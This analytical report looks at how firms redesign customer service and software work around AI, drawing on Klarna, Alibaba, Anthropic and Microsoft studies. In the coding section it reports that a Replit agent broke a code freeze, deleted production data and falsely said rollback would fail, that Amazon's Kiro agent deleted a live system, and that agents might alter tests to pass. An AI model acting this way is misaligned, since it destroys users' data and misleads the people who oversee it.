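Brynjolfsson told SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, that productivity often dips at first because companies have to retrain workers and change their processes, a pattern called the productivity J-curve. Here it rose within a few months without that dip. One likely reason is that agents needed little time or skill to judge whether a suggestion was right. They already knew what the customer had asked, could discard a poor suggestion in seconds, and often learned from the customer's next message whether the advice had worked. New agents also had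 a lot to learn from the best agents' replies. During outages, agents who had used the assistant still did better than they had before they got it.

### Klarna's return to human agents

An assistant of this kind saves only part of an agent's time, because a person still has to handle every chat. Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, went further and had AI answer customers directly. According to the company's February 2024 announcement, reproduced in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna also reported that customers were as satisfied as with human agents and resolved their problems in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before, and that repeat inquiries fell by 25 percent.

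Klarna reported these figures itself, and they may not compare similar problems. If the assistant took the simplest questions, its chats would have been shorter anyway. Customers who gave up would also count as not having contacted Klarna again.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost-cutting in customer service had gone too far, according to Bloomberg's *Klarna Slows AI-Driven Job Cuts With Call for Real People* (2025). Klarna began to recruit people to work remotely so that customers could always reach a person. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* quotes him as saying that putting too much weight on cost had led to "lower quality".

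Fortune (2025) presented this as a reversal by an AI-first company, but Klarna kept the assistant. That same month, Klarna reported that customer service cost $0.19 per transaction in early 2025, down from $0.32 two years earlier, while satisfaction held steady, according to Customer Experience Dive. The assistant can't explain all of that saving, because the comparison starts about a year before its launch. According to the trade publication CXM (2025), Klarna said by November 2025 that the assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million.

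Average satisfaction can hold steady while quality falls, if only a small number of customers with difficult problems get poor help. Siemiatkowski responded by making human staff easier to reach, which suggests that the problem lay more in the handover, and in the cost target behind it, than in the assistant's routine answers. Separate results for customers who needed a person would help settle this.

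By 2026 Klarna had combined AI and human customer service. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* describes an AI assistant available around the clock in more than 25 markets. Customers whose problem it can't solve can ask for a human agent or a callback, and a specialist team handles complex complaints. After customers contact first-line support, Klarna asks them whether it solved their problem and how satisfied they were. In November 2026, Klarna also gave a small group of early users an assistant for shopping, bookings and returns, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant* (2026).

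### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, made a clearer mistake. It introduced a voice bot to sort incoming calls and handle simple requests. According to ITPro, the bank announced in late July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

The Finance Sector Union fought the cuts, and on August 21 the bank withdrew them. The bank admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant, according to the Cootamundra Herald. The bank apologized. It let staff keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave voluntarily, according to iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*.

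The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’* (2025) reports that calls had increased and that managers had to schedule overtime. The bot didn't necessarily fail, since it could have dealt with 2,000 calls a week while the total rose for other reasons. The bank's admission concerns its staffing forecast, and the public accounts contain little evidence about the bot's answers or how it passed calls to people.

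The forecast looks doubtful even if the bank was right about the 2,000 calls. That is about 44 calls a week for each of the 45 jobs, which would fill a full-time job only if every call took about 50 minutes. The bank may have expected other savings, such as shorter calls once the bot had sorted them, but the drop in calls alone could hardly justify the job cuts.

The bank continued to cut jobs after the reversal. *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push* (Henderson, 2026) describes a further round that followed about 300 earlier cuts, although automation directly affected only six positions. The bank has also started a A$90 million program to develop its employees' AI skills.

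### Why Air Canada had to pay

In the Air Canada case, the airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that travelers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after flying. The Civil Resolution Tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been careless, that he had reasonably relied on the statement, and that doing so had caused him a loss.

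Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because of their commercial relationship. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. The airline pointed out that the chatbot had linked to another page with the correct policy. But it could not explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. The tribunal also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

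Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms, but never produced them. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 for the difference in fares, plus interest and fees. Business Law Today notes that this was not a court decision. Under the tribunal's reasoning, a company is liable for a chatbot's error only if the customer shows that the company was careless.

Two conversations with Air Canada's staff could have limited the damage. On the day Moffatt booked the first flight, a representative estimated the reduced fare by telephone. There is no evidence that this representative mentioned the rule against claiming the fare later, and they may not have known what the chatbot had promised. In February, another representative saw a screenshot of the chat and admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but could not or would not correct the mistake, and the airline still refused the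 refund.

### What Alibaba measured

Public accounts of Klarna and Commonwealth Bank include little about what happens after a person takes over. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured this with 647 customer service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping platform. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of them to supervise an LLM agent that handled standardized problems, which made up about 6 percent of all chats. The workers still handled the rest themselves. An algorithm alerted the worker to take over when a request was beyond the agent's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated. Workers could also step in before any alert.

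Across all chats, average length fell by about 3 percent, with no significant change in customer ratings or in how many customers came back with the same problem within a week. Chats about standardized problems became about 15 percent shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Ratings for the supervisors' other chats rose by 0.09 points, apparently because workers switched away from those chats less often. Pay may also have mattered, because Alibaba paid a quality bonus for those chats but not for the standardized ones.

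Wang and colleagues then matched 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that people had handled from the start. They estimated changes in length on a logarithmic scale. The percentages here are exact conversions of those estimates, so the larger ones differ from those in the article.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person took over after a technical alert | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
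| Person took over after a frustration alert | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 percentage points | −0.93 |
| Person took over before any alert | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 percentage points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

Workers could apparently make up for the AI agent's technical limits, although this took extra time. They did much less well with frustrated customers. Alerts about frustration tended to come late in the chat, and workers sent fewer messages after them than after technical alerts (an average of 8.9 versus 10.0). They also made less effort to find information or offer solutions. Wang and colleagues suspect that workers saw little chance of rescuing these chats.

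But late handovers may not explain the whole difference. Customers in the chats with frustration alerts were already upset, while the matched chats presumably included many calm customers. Some of the upset customers would have given a low rating even if a person had helped them from the start. Alibaba randomly assigned workers to the two groups, but it did not randomly assign chats to the different kinds of handover.

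Handover was probably not the main reason for the lower ratings either. If each change in rating is weighted by its share of chats, the chats that the agent finished alone account for roughly two-thirds of the fall. Customers in those chats were no more likely to come back with the same problem, so Wang and colleagues attribute their low ratings to the agent's style of communication. A newer model might do better.

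### The parts of a good handover

The company has to decide what triggers a handover. Alibaba's results favor an early one, before the customer becomes frustrated, but an agent that hands over at every doubt saves little work. Even in this experiment, people took over in 65 percent of the agent's chats. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes that an agent stop and give a reason, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or a decision beyond its authority. If the same reason keeps coming up, the company may need to clarify a policy or give the agent another tool. The agent can also ask a person one question and then continue. For example, if a customer with two orders asks to cancel one, the agent may only need to find out which.

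The person taking over also needs to know what has already happened. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot Studio can pass on the conversation and relevant data, and Intercom can add an AI-written summary of what its agent tried. Neither example shows that the person understands the case before replying. A summary saves reading time, but it can leave out the most important detail. "Customer asked about bereavement fares" would have been an accurate summary of Moffatt's chat, but it would have omitted the chatbot's promise. The summary should therefore come with the full conversation and any promises the AI made.

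Even a well-informed employee can do little without the authority to solve the problem. Klarna says its staff can offer vulnerable customers payment holidays, waive their fees and, where warranted, write off their debt. An airline could similarly let staff honor a chatbot's mistaken promise up to a set amount, so that the customer doesn't have to go to a tribunal.

Finally, the company has to plan for staff to handle harder cases, because the AI takes the easy ones. Suppose that 600 of every 1,000 customers have simple problems that take a person 5 minutes each, and 400 have difficult ones that take 15. If AI resolves all the simple problems, people handle 60 percent fewer cases, but their work falls only from 150 hours to 100. Their average time per case rises from 9 minutes to 15, even though nobody has become slower. A manager who cut staff by 60 percent would have 60 hours of labor for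 100 hours of work, and would need spare capacity beyond those 100 hours to keep waiting times down.

The harder mix of cases also affects who should do the work. Wang and colleagues suggest that specialist supervisors might notice trouble sooner, but would spend their days with frustrated customers and could lose touch with ordinary service work. Workers who supervise and also handle their own chats keep their skills and, at Alibaba, got better ratings on those chats, but they may step in too late. New staff can no longer learn on the simple cases. An assistant like the one Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied could help them with difficult cases, because its gains were largest for moderately rare problems. However, it may offer no suggestions on a topic with too little training data.

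## Software development: when agents wait for people

At Alibaba, people took over most of the chats that the LLM agent started. Software developers can leave a coding agent alone for much longer, and many run several at once. The agents then produce work faster than anyone can check it. How much a company gains from the extra code depends on what happens to it next.

### How a code change reaches users

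Suppose the online retailer from the earlier example wants its website to show customers when a refund will arrive. A developer edits a copy of the site's code and saves the edits as commits, which are recorded changes that colleagues can inspect and undo. The developer then opens a pull request, asking to merge the commits into the company's main code. Automated tests run first. One might create a fake refund and check that the page shows the right date. A second developer then reads the change and approves it or asks for corrections. Once it is approved and merged, the company releases the new version to production, the live system that customers use. If something breaks, the company can roll back to the previous version.

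These steps catch different mistakes. Tests take minutes but cover only what somebody thought to test. A reviewer might notice that the new page lets one customer see another's refund, a fault no test checked for. Other faults appear only in production, when thousands of people use the site at once.

A coding agent can write a change, run the tests and fix whatever fails. If a colleague still has to read every line, the process is drop-in automation with an approval step. The company can produce more code, but its reviewers have no more time. A team that reviews 20 changes in ten hours a week spends an average of 30 minutes on each. If agents increase the number to 100, the team can spend six minutes on each, let 80 wait, or find another way to check them.

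### More agent hours, the same human attention

Anthropic reports that the proportion of projects with coding agent activity on GitHub, where developers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025. In the first of two studies of its own staff, Anthropic (2025) found that its engineers merged 67 percent more pull requests per day after the company adopted Claude Code. But more than half of the 132 engineers and researchers surveyed said they could "fully delegate" at most 20 percent of their work.

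The second study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026), reports that agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August. Park's Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), gives a ratio of 19 to one for the research organization and explains the calculation. The researchers added up the time of all the agents in sessions employees had started, including agents working in parallel, and assumed that each employee worked 40 hours a week. They excluded waits of more than 30 minutes, so the agents' hours may include some shorter waits. The ratio would also be lower if employees worked more than 40 hours.

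Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input.

Employees could not have kept up with their agents by reading faster. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even nontechnical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produced. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the weekly reading time by department: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. The estimates assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which is too fast for checking a contract or code. Much of what an agent writes along the way probably doesn't need a reader, though.

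Employees responded by spending more time managing their agents. This "meta-work" includes writing instructions for agents, planning their work and building dashboards to monitor them. Its share of Claude sessions rose from 10 to 22 percent, and was highest among infrastructure staff, at 29 percent. These percentages are approximate because the researchers had an automatic classifier sort 2,000 one-line summaries of chats. Some employees had one agent review another's output, or set up an agent to sort requests from the others. These employees were redesigning their own work. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 customer companies, also found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing work.

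Coordination with colleagues took more time too. The median employee spent 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier. The company's growth explains part of this, but the increase was still 16 percent among technical staff who do not manage anyone.

### Whether idle agents matter

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, notes that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. An agent that waits overnight for an answer may cost the company very little, whereas an employee who rushes to answer it may approve something harmful. Waiting is expensive when it delays valuable work, such as repairing a broken checkout page. The 80 percent figure does not distinguish that repair from a small improvement nobody needs this month.

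Hochstein also criticizes agents for communicating urgency badly. One Anthropic engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as for a bleeding finger. The engineer has to open each request to find out whether it matters. Hochstein connects this with automation research from the early 2000s, in which researchers argued that a machine needs some model of what its human partners are doing and know. Without one, an agent cannot tell when an interruption is worthwhile. If Hochstein is right, a company may gain more by ranking requests well than by answering them all sooner.

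### Why more commits may not mean more value

Park reports that Anthropic's engineers each made 5.1 times as many commits as in December 2025. But a commit can be anything from a corrected spelling mistake to a major new feature, and a developer can divide the same work into one commit or ten. In the 2025 survey, staff estimated that 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without Claude. Although some of it was useful, such as tests and documentation, this extra work was presumably worth less on average than the work they would have done anyway. Amazon's engineering leaders take a similar view of what to measure. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) announced a revised guideline for the company's software engineers that puts outcomes ahead of which tools they use.

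Anthropic also sells Claude, so it benefits from evidence that Claude makes people productive, and it did not release the raw data. Sales per representative and contracts processed rose too, and these measures are closer to business results than commits are. But the company tripled in size within a year while its revenue surged, and salespeople close more deals when more customers want the product.

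To isolate the agents' effect, the researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted them with 74 who did not, tracking each person month by month. Engineers added much more code after adopting agents. But they chose when to adopt them, and some may have done so because they were about to start a large coding project, which would have increased their output anyway.

To check whether agents wrote worse code, the researchers compared it with code that the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. Engineers deleted or reverted the two at similar rates. This is encouraging, but engineers may have given agents the easier tasks. In 2025 they said they preferred to delegate work that was easy to verify. The deletion measure also covers only 90 days, so it misses faults that take longer to appear. The comparison does not show that human review is unnecessary, because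 it did not test what happens when nobody checks the agents' code.

Independent evidence is less favorable, though some of it is out of date. In July 2025 METR, an AI research nonprofit, published a randomized trial in which 16 experienced developers were 19 percent slower with AI, according to AI Native Landscape. Coding agents have improved so much since then that the trial is weak evidence of how fast developers work now. Its more lasting lesson is that the developers overestimated how much AI had helped them. That is a good reason not to rely on self-reported estimates, such as the 50 percent productivity gain Anthropic's staff reported in the 2025 survey.

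AI Native Landscape also cites a Carnegie Mellon University study that found a 40.7 percent increase in code complexity. Complex code can work well, but people need longer to understand it, so the next reviewer may have to spend the time that the first developer saved. Similarly, some of Anthropic's staff said in 2025 that certain tasks took them longer with Claude than without it, because they had to clean up its code or work out how it functioned.

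### Permission prompts

Claude Code's permission prompts let developers approve an agent's actions while it is still working. They can prevent harm that code review comes too late to stop, such as a command deleting files before there is a finished change to review.

Developers can stop paying attention to these prompts, much as the refund clerk might stop reading drafts. Hembree (2026) reports in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon's top security engineer considers this kind of approval broken because people become unreliable when they do it repeatedly.

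People could give each prompt more attention if there were fewer of them, and agents have come to need people less often. In the 2025 study, Claude Code completed about 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier. But the company then needs another safeguard for the actions nobody sees.

An approval prompt may also omit the fact the developer most needs. A command to delete a table of customer records is harmless in a test database and disastrous in the live one, but it can look identical in both, so the developer has to know which database the agent is connected to.

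### How Replit and Amazon responded to failures

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using Replit, a service on which people build software by describing it to an AI agent. He had told the agent not to change the code during a freeze, but it deleted data from his production database. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the application was a demo, although the data were real, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

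At the time, Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production, so one bad command from the agent could destroy live data. Lemkin's written instruction was the main safeguard. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. He also announced better rollback and a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

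Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported the separate databases as a beta release. Replit's documentation now describes them as standard. The agent's sessions connect to the development database, and a published application has its own. The agent can still make the same mistake, but it would normally destroy only test data. A faulty change can still damage live data after the user publishes it, so testing is still necessary.

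Amazon's case is less clear, because the company disputes much of the reporting. Its retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. The Financial Times obtained an internal briefing that described a "trend of incidents" linked to "Gen-AI assisted changes", among other factors. The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

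Amazon says the reports of new approval requirements are false. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, also reports that Amazon denies that junior engineers need a senior colleague's approval.

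The internal documents do suggest that managers were worried. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites CNBC's account of a note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge. Treadwell wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, and that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the store. That friction could mean an approval rule, more tests or slower releases. The case is therefore weak evidence that Amazon went back to human approval, and it provides no evidence about whether such approval works.

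Senior approval might have helped in the wiki incident if the senior engineer had known that the page was out of date. But Amazon says its systems allowed one team's error to have a broader impact than it should have, which suggests limiting how far a single change can spread instead. That would protect the store whether the error came from a bad wiki page, a bad AI tool or a tired engineer.

An earlier dispute at Amazon also concerned access. In December 2025 an AWS service failed after Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, deleted and rebuilt part of a production system, according to Last Week in AWS. Amazon blamed misconfigured access permissions and said any developer tool could have caused the same problem, GeekWire reports. Even if Amazon is right, an agent makes wrong permissions more dangerous, because it can use them quickly and without the hesitation a person might feel before deleting a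 live system.

Unlike an approval rule, Replit's remedy works even when nobody is paying attention. It was also unusually easy to choose, since an agent building an application rarely needs to touch live customer data. Amazon's engineers have to change the live store every day, so they can't simply keep their tools away from it.

### What can replace line-by-line review

If people can't read all the code, a company can specify more of what it wants beforehand and limit the damage afterwards. Developers can write tests before the agent begins. For the refund page, the tests might check that it shows the correct date, works when a payment fails and never displays another customer's order. The agent then revises its code until the tests pass. People only have to read the tests, which are often shorter than the code. However, the tests miss any requirement that nobody thought of. If the agent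 writes the tests, it can repeat a misunderstanding in both the tests and the code. An agent might also change a test to make its code pass, so it should not have permission to edit the tests.

With gradual release, the company gives the new version to a small share of users and watches for errors before giving it to more. Suppose the retailer has a million customers a day and starts with 1 percent of them, or 10,000. A fault that breaks checkout for one customer in 50 would affect about 200 people on the first day, enough for the company to notice and stop. A fault that affects one customer in 100,000 would have about a 90 percent chance of affecting nobody in the first group. After full release, it would affect about ten customers every day.

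Gradual release can also miss faults that depend on unusual conditions. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a fix that Microsoft released in July 2026 for the servers in front of Microsoft 365, its office software. The fix contained a bug that made the servers lock up under a certain kind of load, and it was in use worldwide for more than three months before it contributed to a major outage in November. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, and Woodruff believes that people had written, reviewed and tested the software in the traditional way. Woodruff sees this as a warning against weakening review. But it also shows that traditional review can miss serious faults, so a fair test of any replacement would compare it with what reviewers catch in practice.

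Automatic rollback limits how long a fault lasts. Monitoring software tracks measures such as failed payments and restores the previous version when one crosses a set limit. This can happen in minutes, even at night, but only if the fault affects something the company measures. If the refund page shows a plausible but wrong date, the company will not know until customers complain. Restoring old code also does not restore deleted data, recall an email or reverse a payment. Lemkin, for example, needed a backup of the database.

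The automation can also fail. In October 2025, a fault in software that automatically managed internet addresses for DynamoDB, an AWS database service, erased the service's address in one region, and the disruption spread through AWS. Hall (2026) notes in *AI code quality* that the published cause was a defect in the automation, not AI-written code. A company that depends on automatic release and rollback therefore has to test those systems too and keep people who can operate without them.

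People can then concentrate on the design and on the riskiest changes. Before an agent starts, a senior developer can ask whether the feature should exist, which data it needs and how to undo it. Anthropic's engineers said in 2025 that they generally kept high-level design for themselves. After the agent finishes, someone can still read every line that affects payments, passwords or data deletion, much as the refund company plans to send doubtful requests to a specialist.

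Sorting changes by risk is the weak point, because a small change can have large effects. Someone who corrects a setting may not realize that the payment system also uses it. Rules based on which files a change modifies are easy to enforce but will miss some of these connections. A second agent can help identify risky changes, but it may overlook the same connections as the agent that wrote the code.

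Reviewing designs and risky changes also requires experience. One Anthropic security engineer described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented junior engineer, and thought only someone with experience would have seen the problem. Some of the engineer's colleagues worried that by writing less code, they were losing the skills they needed to criticize it. Meanwhile, the share of junior people among Anthropic's new technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent. Hochstein points out that senior engineers start as junior ones. A company that relies on a few expert reviewers will eventually have to replace them, so it needs to give less experienced developers code to write and review, even when an agent could do it faster.

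## What studies of firms show about redesign and productivity

One company's experience, such as Replit's or Klarna's, cannot show what companies in general gain from redesigning their work. To measure that, researchers would need to give many firms the same AI tools and get only some of them to reorganize. One experiment with startups came close. Most other research on firms either relies on what people say about their own company's reorganization or measures what happens when employees get a new tool and little else changes.

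### An experiment with 515 startups

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports on 515 fast-growing startups that took part in an online program for founders in fall 2025. All of them received technical training, access to the most advanced AI models and credits to pay for using them, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard (*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganized their production, teams and business models around AI. The other startups attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

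The startups that studied the cases found 44 percent more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12 percent more tasks, were 18 percent more likely to acquire paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Their demand for outside investment was 39.5 percent lower, while their demand for labor was about the same. Since both groups had the same tools and technical training, Kim and colleagues conclude that many firms are held back by the difficulty of discovering where AI is valuable in their work, which they call the "mapping problem".

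Some of the startups changed a great deal. One field-services startup replaced the usual chain of dispatcher, scheduler, bookkeeper and debt collector with a series of AI modules. Another built a system that classified jobs, checked compliance and priced bids. The company hired no technical staff and went from no revenue to $40,000 and four paying customers during the program.

Such successes strongly affect the average, because the revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of startups. If 100 startups earn $1,000 each, and ten of them grow to $10,000 while the other 90 stay the same, average revenue rises to 1.9 times its earlier level even though most of the startups gained nothing. For a founder, the result therefore means a better chance of a big success rather than a likely doubling of sales.

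The 39.5 percent fall in demand for capital may not be money saved. Kim, Kim and Koning (2025) registered their plan for the experiment, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, on the day the program began. They planned to measure demand for capital by how much investment founders expected to need, so the fall is a change in expectations. Revenue and demand for capital were both secondary outcomes. One of the three primary outcomes was whether a startup was still operating six months after the program, which could not yet be known when the paper came out in March 2026. Another was the number of AI uses, which founders reported themselves, and those who had just spent weeks looking for uses may also have been better at listing them.

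More importantly for the question of redesign, the experiment randomized information, not redesign itself. The workshops encouraged founders to "reimagine" how their company produced things, but founders decided whether to do it. Presumably some who studied the cases reorganized very little, and some in the other group may have reorganized anyway. If the workshops had affected revenue only through redesign, the researchers could have estimated the effect of redesign by dividing the revenue gain by the increase in the share of startups that redesigned. But the workshops also encouraged founders to build AI into their products, which can bring in revenue even if the company's own work stays the same.

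A startup also has little to redesign, because it has few settled procedures, few employees who are used to them and few customers to serve during the change. It is like a manufacturer building a new plant in the 1920s, while a large insurer or bank is more like the owner of an old factory that still worked. The experiment is good evidence that a young company can gain a lot from knowing how others have reorganized, but much weaker evidence of what an established company would gain.

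### Startups built around AI

Kim and Koning, two of the same researchers, also studied companies built around AI from the start. *AI-Native Firms* (2026) covers American startups that first raised venture capital between 2020 and 2024, along with companies from the startup accelerator Y Combinator. The AI-native startups had 25 percent fewer people than other startups of the same age and industry. Engineers made up a 13 percent larger share of their staff, while the shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15 percent smaller. Their hierarchies were also flatter, by half a level of seniority.

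Investors valued the two kinds of company about equally, which Kim and Koning take to mean that the AI-native companies create more value per employee. Revenue or profit per employee would be better evidence, because a valuation reflects what investors hope a company will earn, and investors were enthusiastic about AI in those years.

Kim and Koning distinguish between using AI to change how people work inside a company and building AI into what the company sells. They find that building AI into the product is a primary way the startups they study manage without large teams. A startup that sells automated legal research, for example, needs fewer researchers because its software does the research for the client. A law firm that wanted a similarly small team would have to change what it sells as well as how its people work.

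### What Anthropic's customers reported

Evidence on established companies comes mostly from interviews and surveys. For *Working with AI*, Anthropic's economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 American companies, including manufacturers, law firms, hedge funds, truckers and publishers. They recorded nearly 300 uses of AI. According to AI Founders' *Anthropic Asked 58 Customers Where AI Paid Off* (2026), the more valuable uses involved the most organizational change. The less valuable ones included presentation helpers and quick data queries, which employees could adopt without changing anything else. An operations director at a hotel services company explained the problem with giving each employee a tool: "The individual doesn't have the authority to change the work."

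Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026) reports that some companies broadened jobs so that one person could run a whole workflow, much as the case managers did at Mutual Benefit Life. Others moved staff to work that AI could not do and that had become a bottleneck, such as code review, sales judgment and strategic decisions. *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, reports that at one law firm where AI now writes first drafts of some documents, junior and senior lawyers review the drafts together so that the juniors still learn to judge them.

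About 55 percent of the uses raised output or quality, but about 19 percent produced no business value. In roughly a quarter of those failures, reviewing AI output used up the time AI had saved. The most common complaint was having too much AI output to review, which interviewees mentioned 49 times, compared with 43 for employee resistance, 42 for the need for expert review and testing, and four for regulation.

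Sometimes the people who saved time were not the ones who had to do the reviewing. At one company, heavy users sent the IT team Claude-written instructions up to seven pages long, which staff called "Claude grenades". A message that took the sender seconds could take the recipient more than ten minutes to understand. Surveying only the senders would show a large productivity gain and miss the time the recipients lost.

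AI Founders concludes that better models will lengthen the review queue because they produce more. That will happen if a company reads every page regardless of the model's quality. But a better model also makes fewer mistakes, and a company that has measured the model's error rate can check only a sample of the output, or only the risky part.

The link between reorganization and value is hard to interpret. All 58 companies use Claude, so the study missed companies that abandoned it or never bought it, and the researchers chose the sample for variety, not to represent the economy. Anthropic also profits when companies believe that a deeper commitment to AI brings greater benefits. The judgments of value came from interviews, and a manager who has moved people into new jobs for an AI project has a motive to believe the project was worthwhile.

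Cause and effect may also run the other way, because a company is more likely to reorganize around a tool that already looks valuable. A company wouldn't create a new department for a tool that helps make presentations, and the tool would still be worth little if it did. The scale of a project could also explain both the reorganization and the value, since automating a whole claims process affects more money and more people than speeding up a memo does. To find out what reorganization adds, researchers would have to compare companies that used the same tool for the same purpose but reorganized to different degrees.

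Some of the redesigns described in the interviews failed. According to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI系統做得出來卻推不動* (2026), some companies built automated systems and then shelved them, or even went back to the manual process. The reasons included staff objections, unfair distribution of the remaining work and a lack of supporting measures. One of the companies was a law firm. At a law firm, possibly the same one, a central team designed automations that became "zombie" apps hardly anyone used.

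Letting employees build their own tools avoids some of this resistance, but someone has to maintain the tools. One team replaced a $10,000-a-year product with its own deal tracker, and another rebuilt an old application that would have cost $250,000 to replace. Of about 100 such tools the researchers could classify, 80 percent automated tasks people had done by hand. The savings shrink if a tool needs regular repairs, and may disappear when the only person who understands it leaves. The operations director of a large law firm decided against building a recruitment dashboard this way after working out the costs.

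Researchers at MIT, which does not sell an AI model, have studied similar questions. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) draws on three years of interviews and workshops with more than fifty companies. One common aim was to relieve bottlenecks, where a growing number of simple tasks kept workers from more valuable work. Armstrong and Shah describe companies doing this by using generative AI to speed up near-routine tasks, which a company can often do without reorganizing first.

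### Copilot in 66 large firms

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of how employees use a general-purpose assistant when their company has not redesigned any work processes. The trial followed 7,137 workers at 66 firms for six months each, between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds an LLM to Microsoft's email, document and meeting software. Copilot can summarize a long email exchange, draft a reply or list what people agreed to do in a meeting. The firms did not tell workers to use it for particular tasks.

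Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Workers with Copilot spent 1.3 hours less, a reduction of about 11 percent. For people who used it in at least half of the weeks, Dillon and colleagues estimate a reduction of 3.6 hours, or 31 percent. They could not simply compare these regular users with everyone else, because people who choose to use a tool often may differ in other ways. Instead, their method in effect divides the average saving by the share of workers whom a license turned into regular users, which their figures imply was about 36 percent:

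saving per regular user = 1.29 hours ÷ 0.36 ≈ 3.6 hours

This calculation assumes that occasional users saved no time. If they saved any, the true figure for regular users is lower than 3.6 hours.

Workers spent as much time in meetings as before (about five hours a week), even though they used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. They did not complete significantly more documents either. Dillon and colleagues' explanation is that employees can change how they handle email on their own but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten or cancel a meeting. Most participants had only one close colleague with Copilot, so they were in a poor position to change how their team worked.

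Dillon and colleagues also looked for signs that people held more useful meetings in the same amount of time, such as a shift away from recurring meetings, and found almost none. But two other results fit the coordination explanation less well. First, the clearest time savings on documents came when several people had edited them. Regular users finished these about 25 percent faster, while documents with a single author took as long as before. Second, workers who had more colleagues with Copilot did not change their meetings more than others did. This is a weak test because even in the half of the sample with more Copilot users around them, only 37 percent of close colleagues had it on average.

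Workers with a license used Copilot in 6 percent of weeks on average at one firm and 75 percent at another. A worker's firm predicted their use about twice as well as their earlier habits with email, meetings and documents did. Dillon and colleagues suspect that training and management caused the differences between firms, but they had no data on either.

The trial has other limits. Three of its four authors worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. The researchers recorded how long people spent in each program but not what they wrote, so they could not tell whether the work got better or worse. Microsoft invited only very large, mainly multinational firms, according to a companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025). Copilot was also new and has changed since. The trial can show that the tool alone left meetings as they were, but it did not test whether a redesign would have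 shortened them, because no group of firms redesigned its meetings around Copilot.

### When people hand over a whole task

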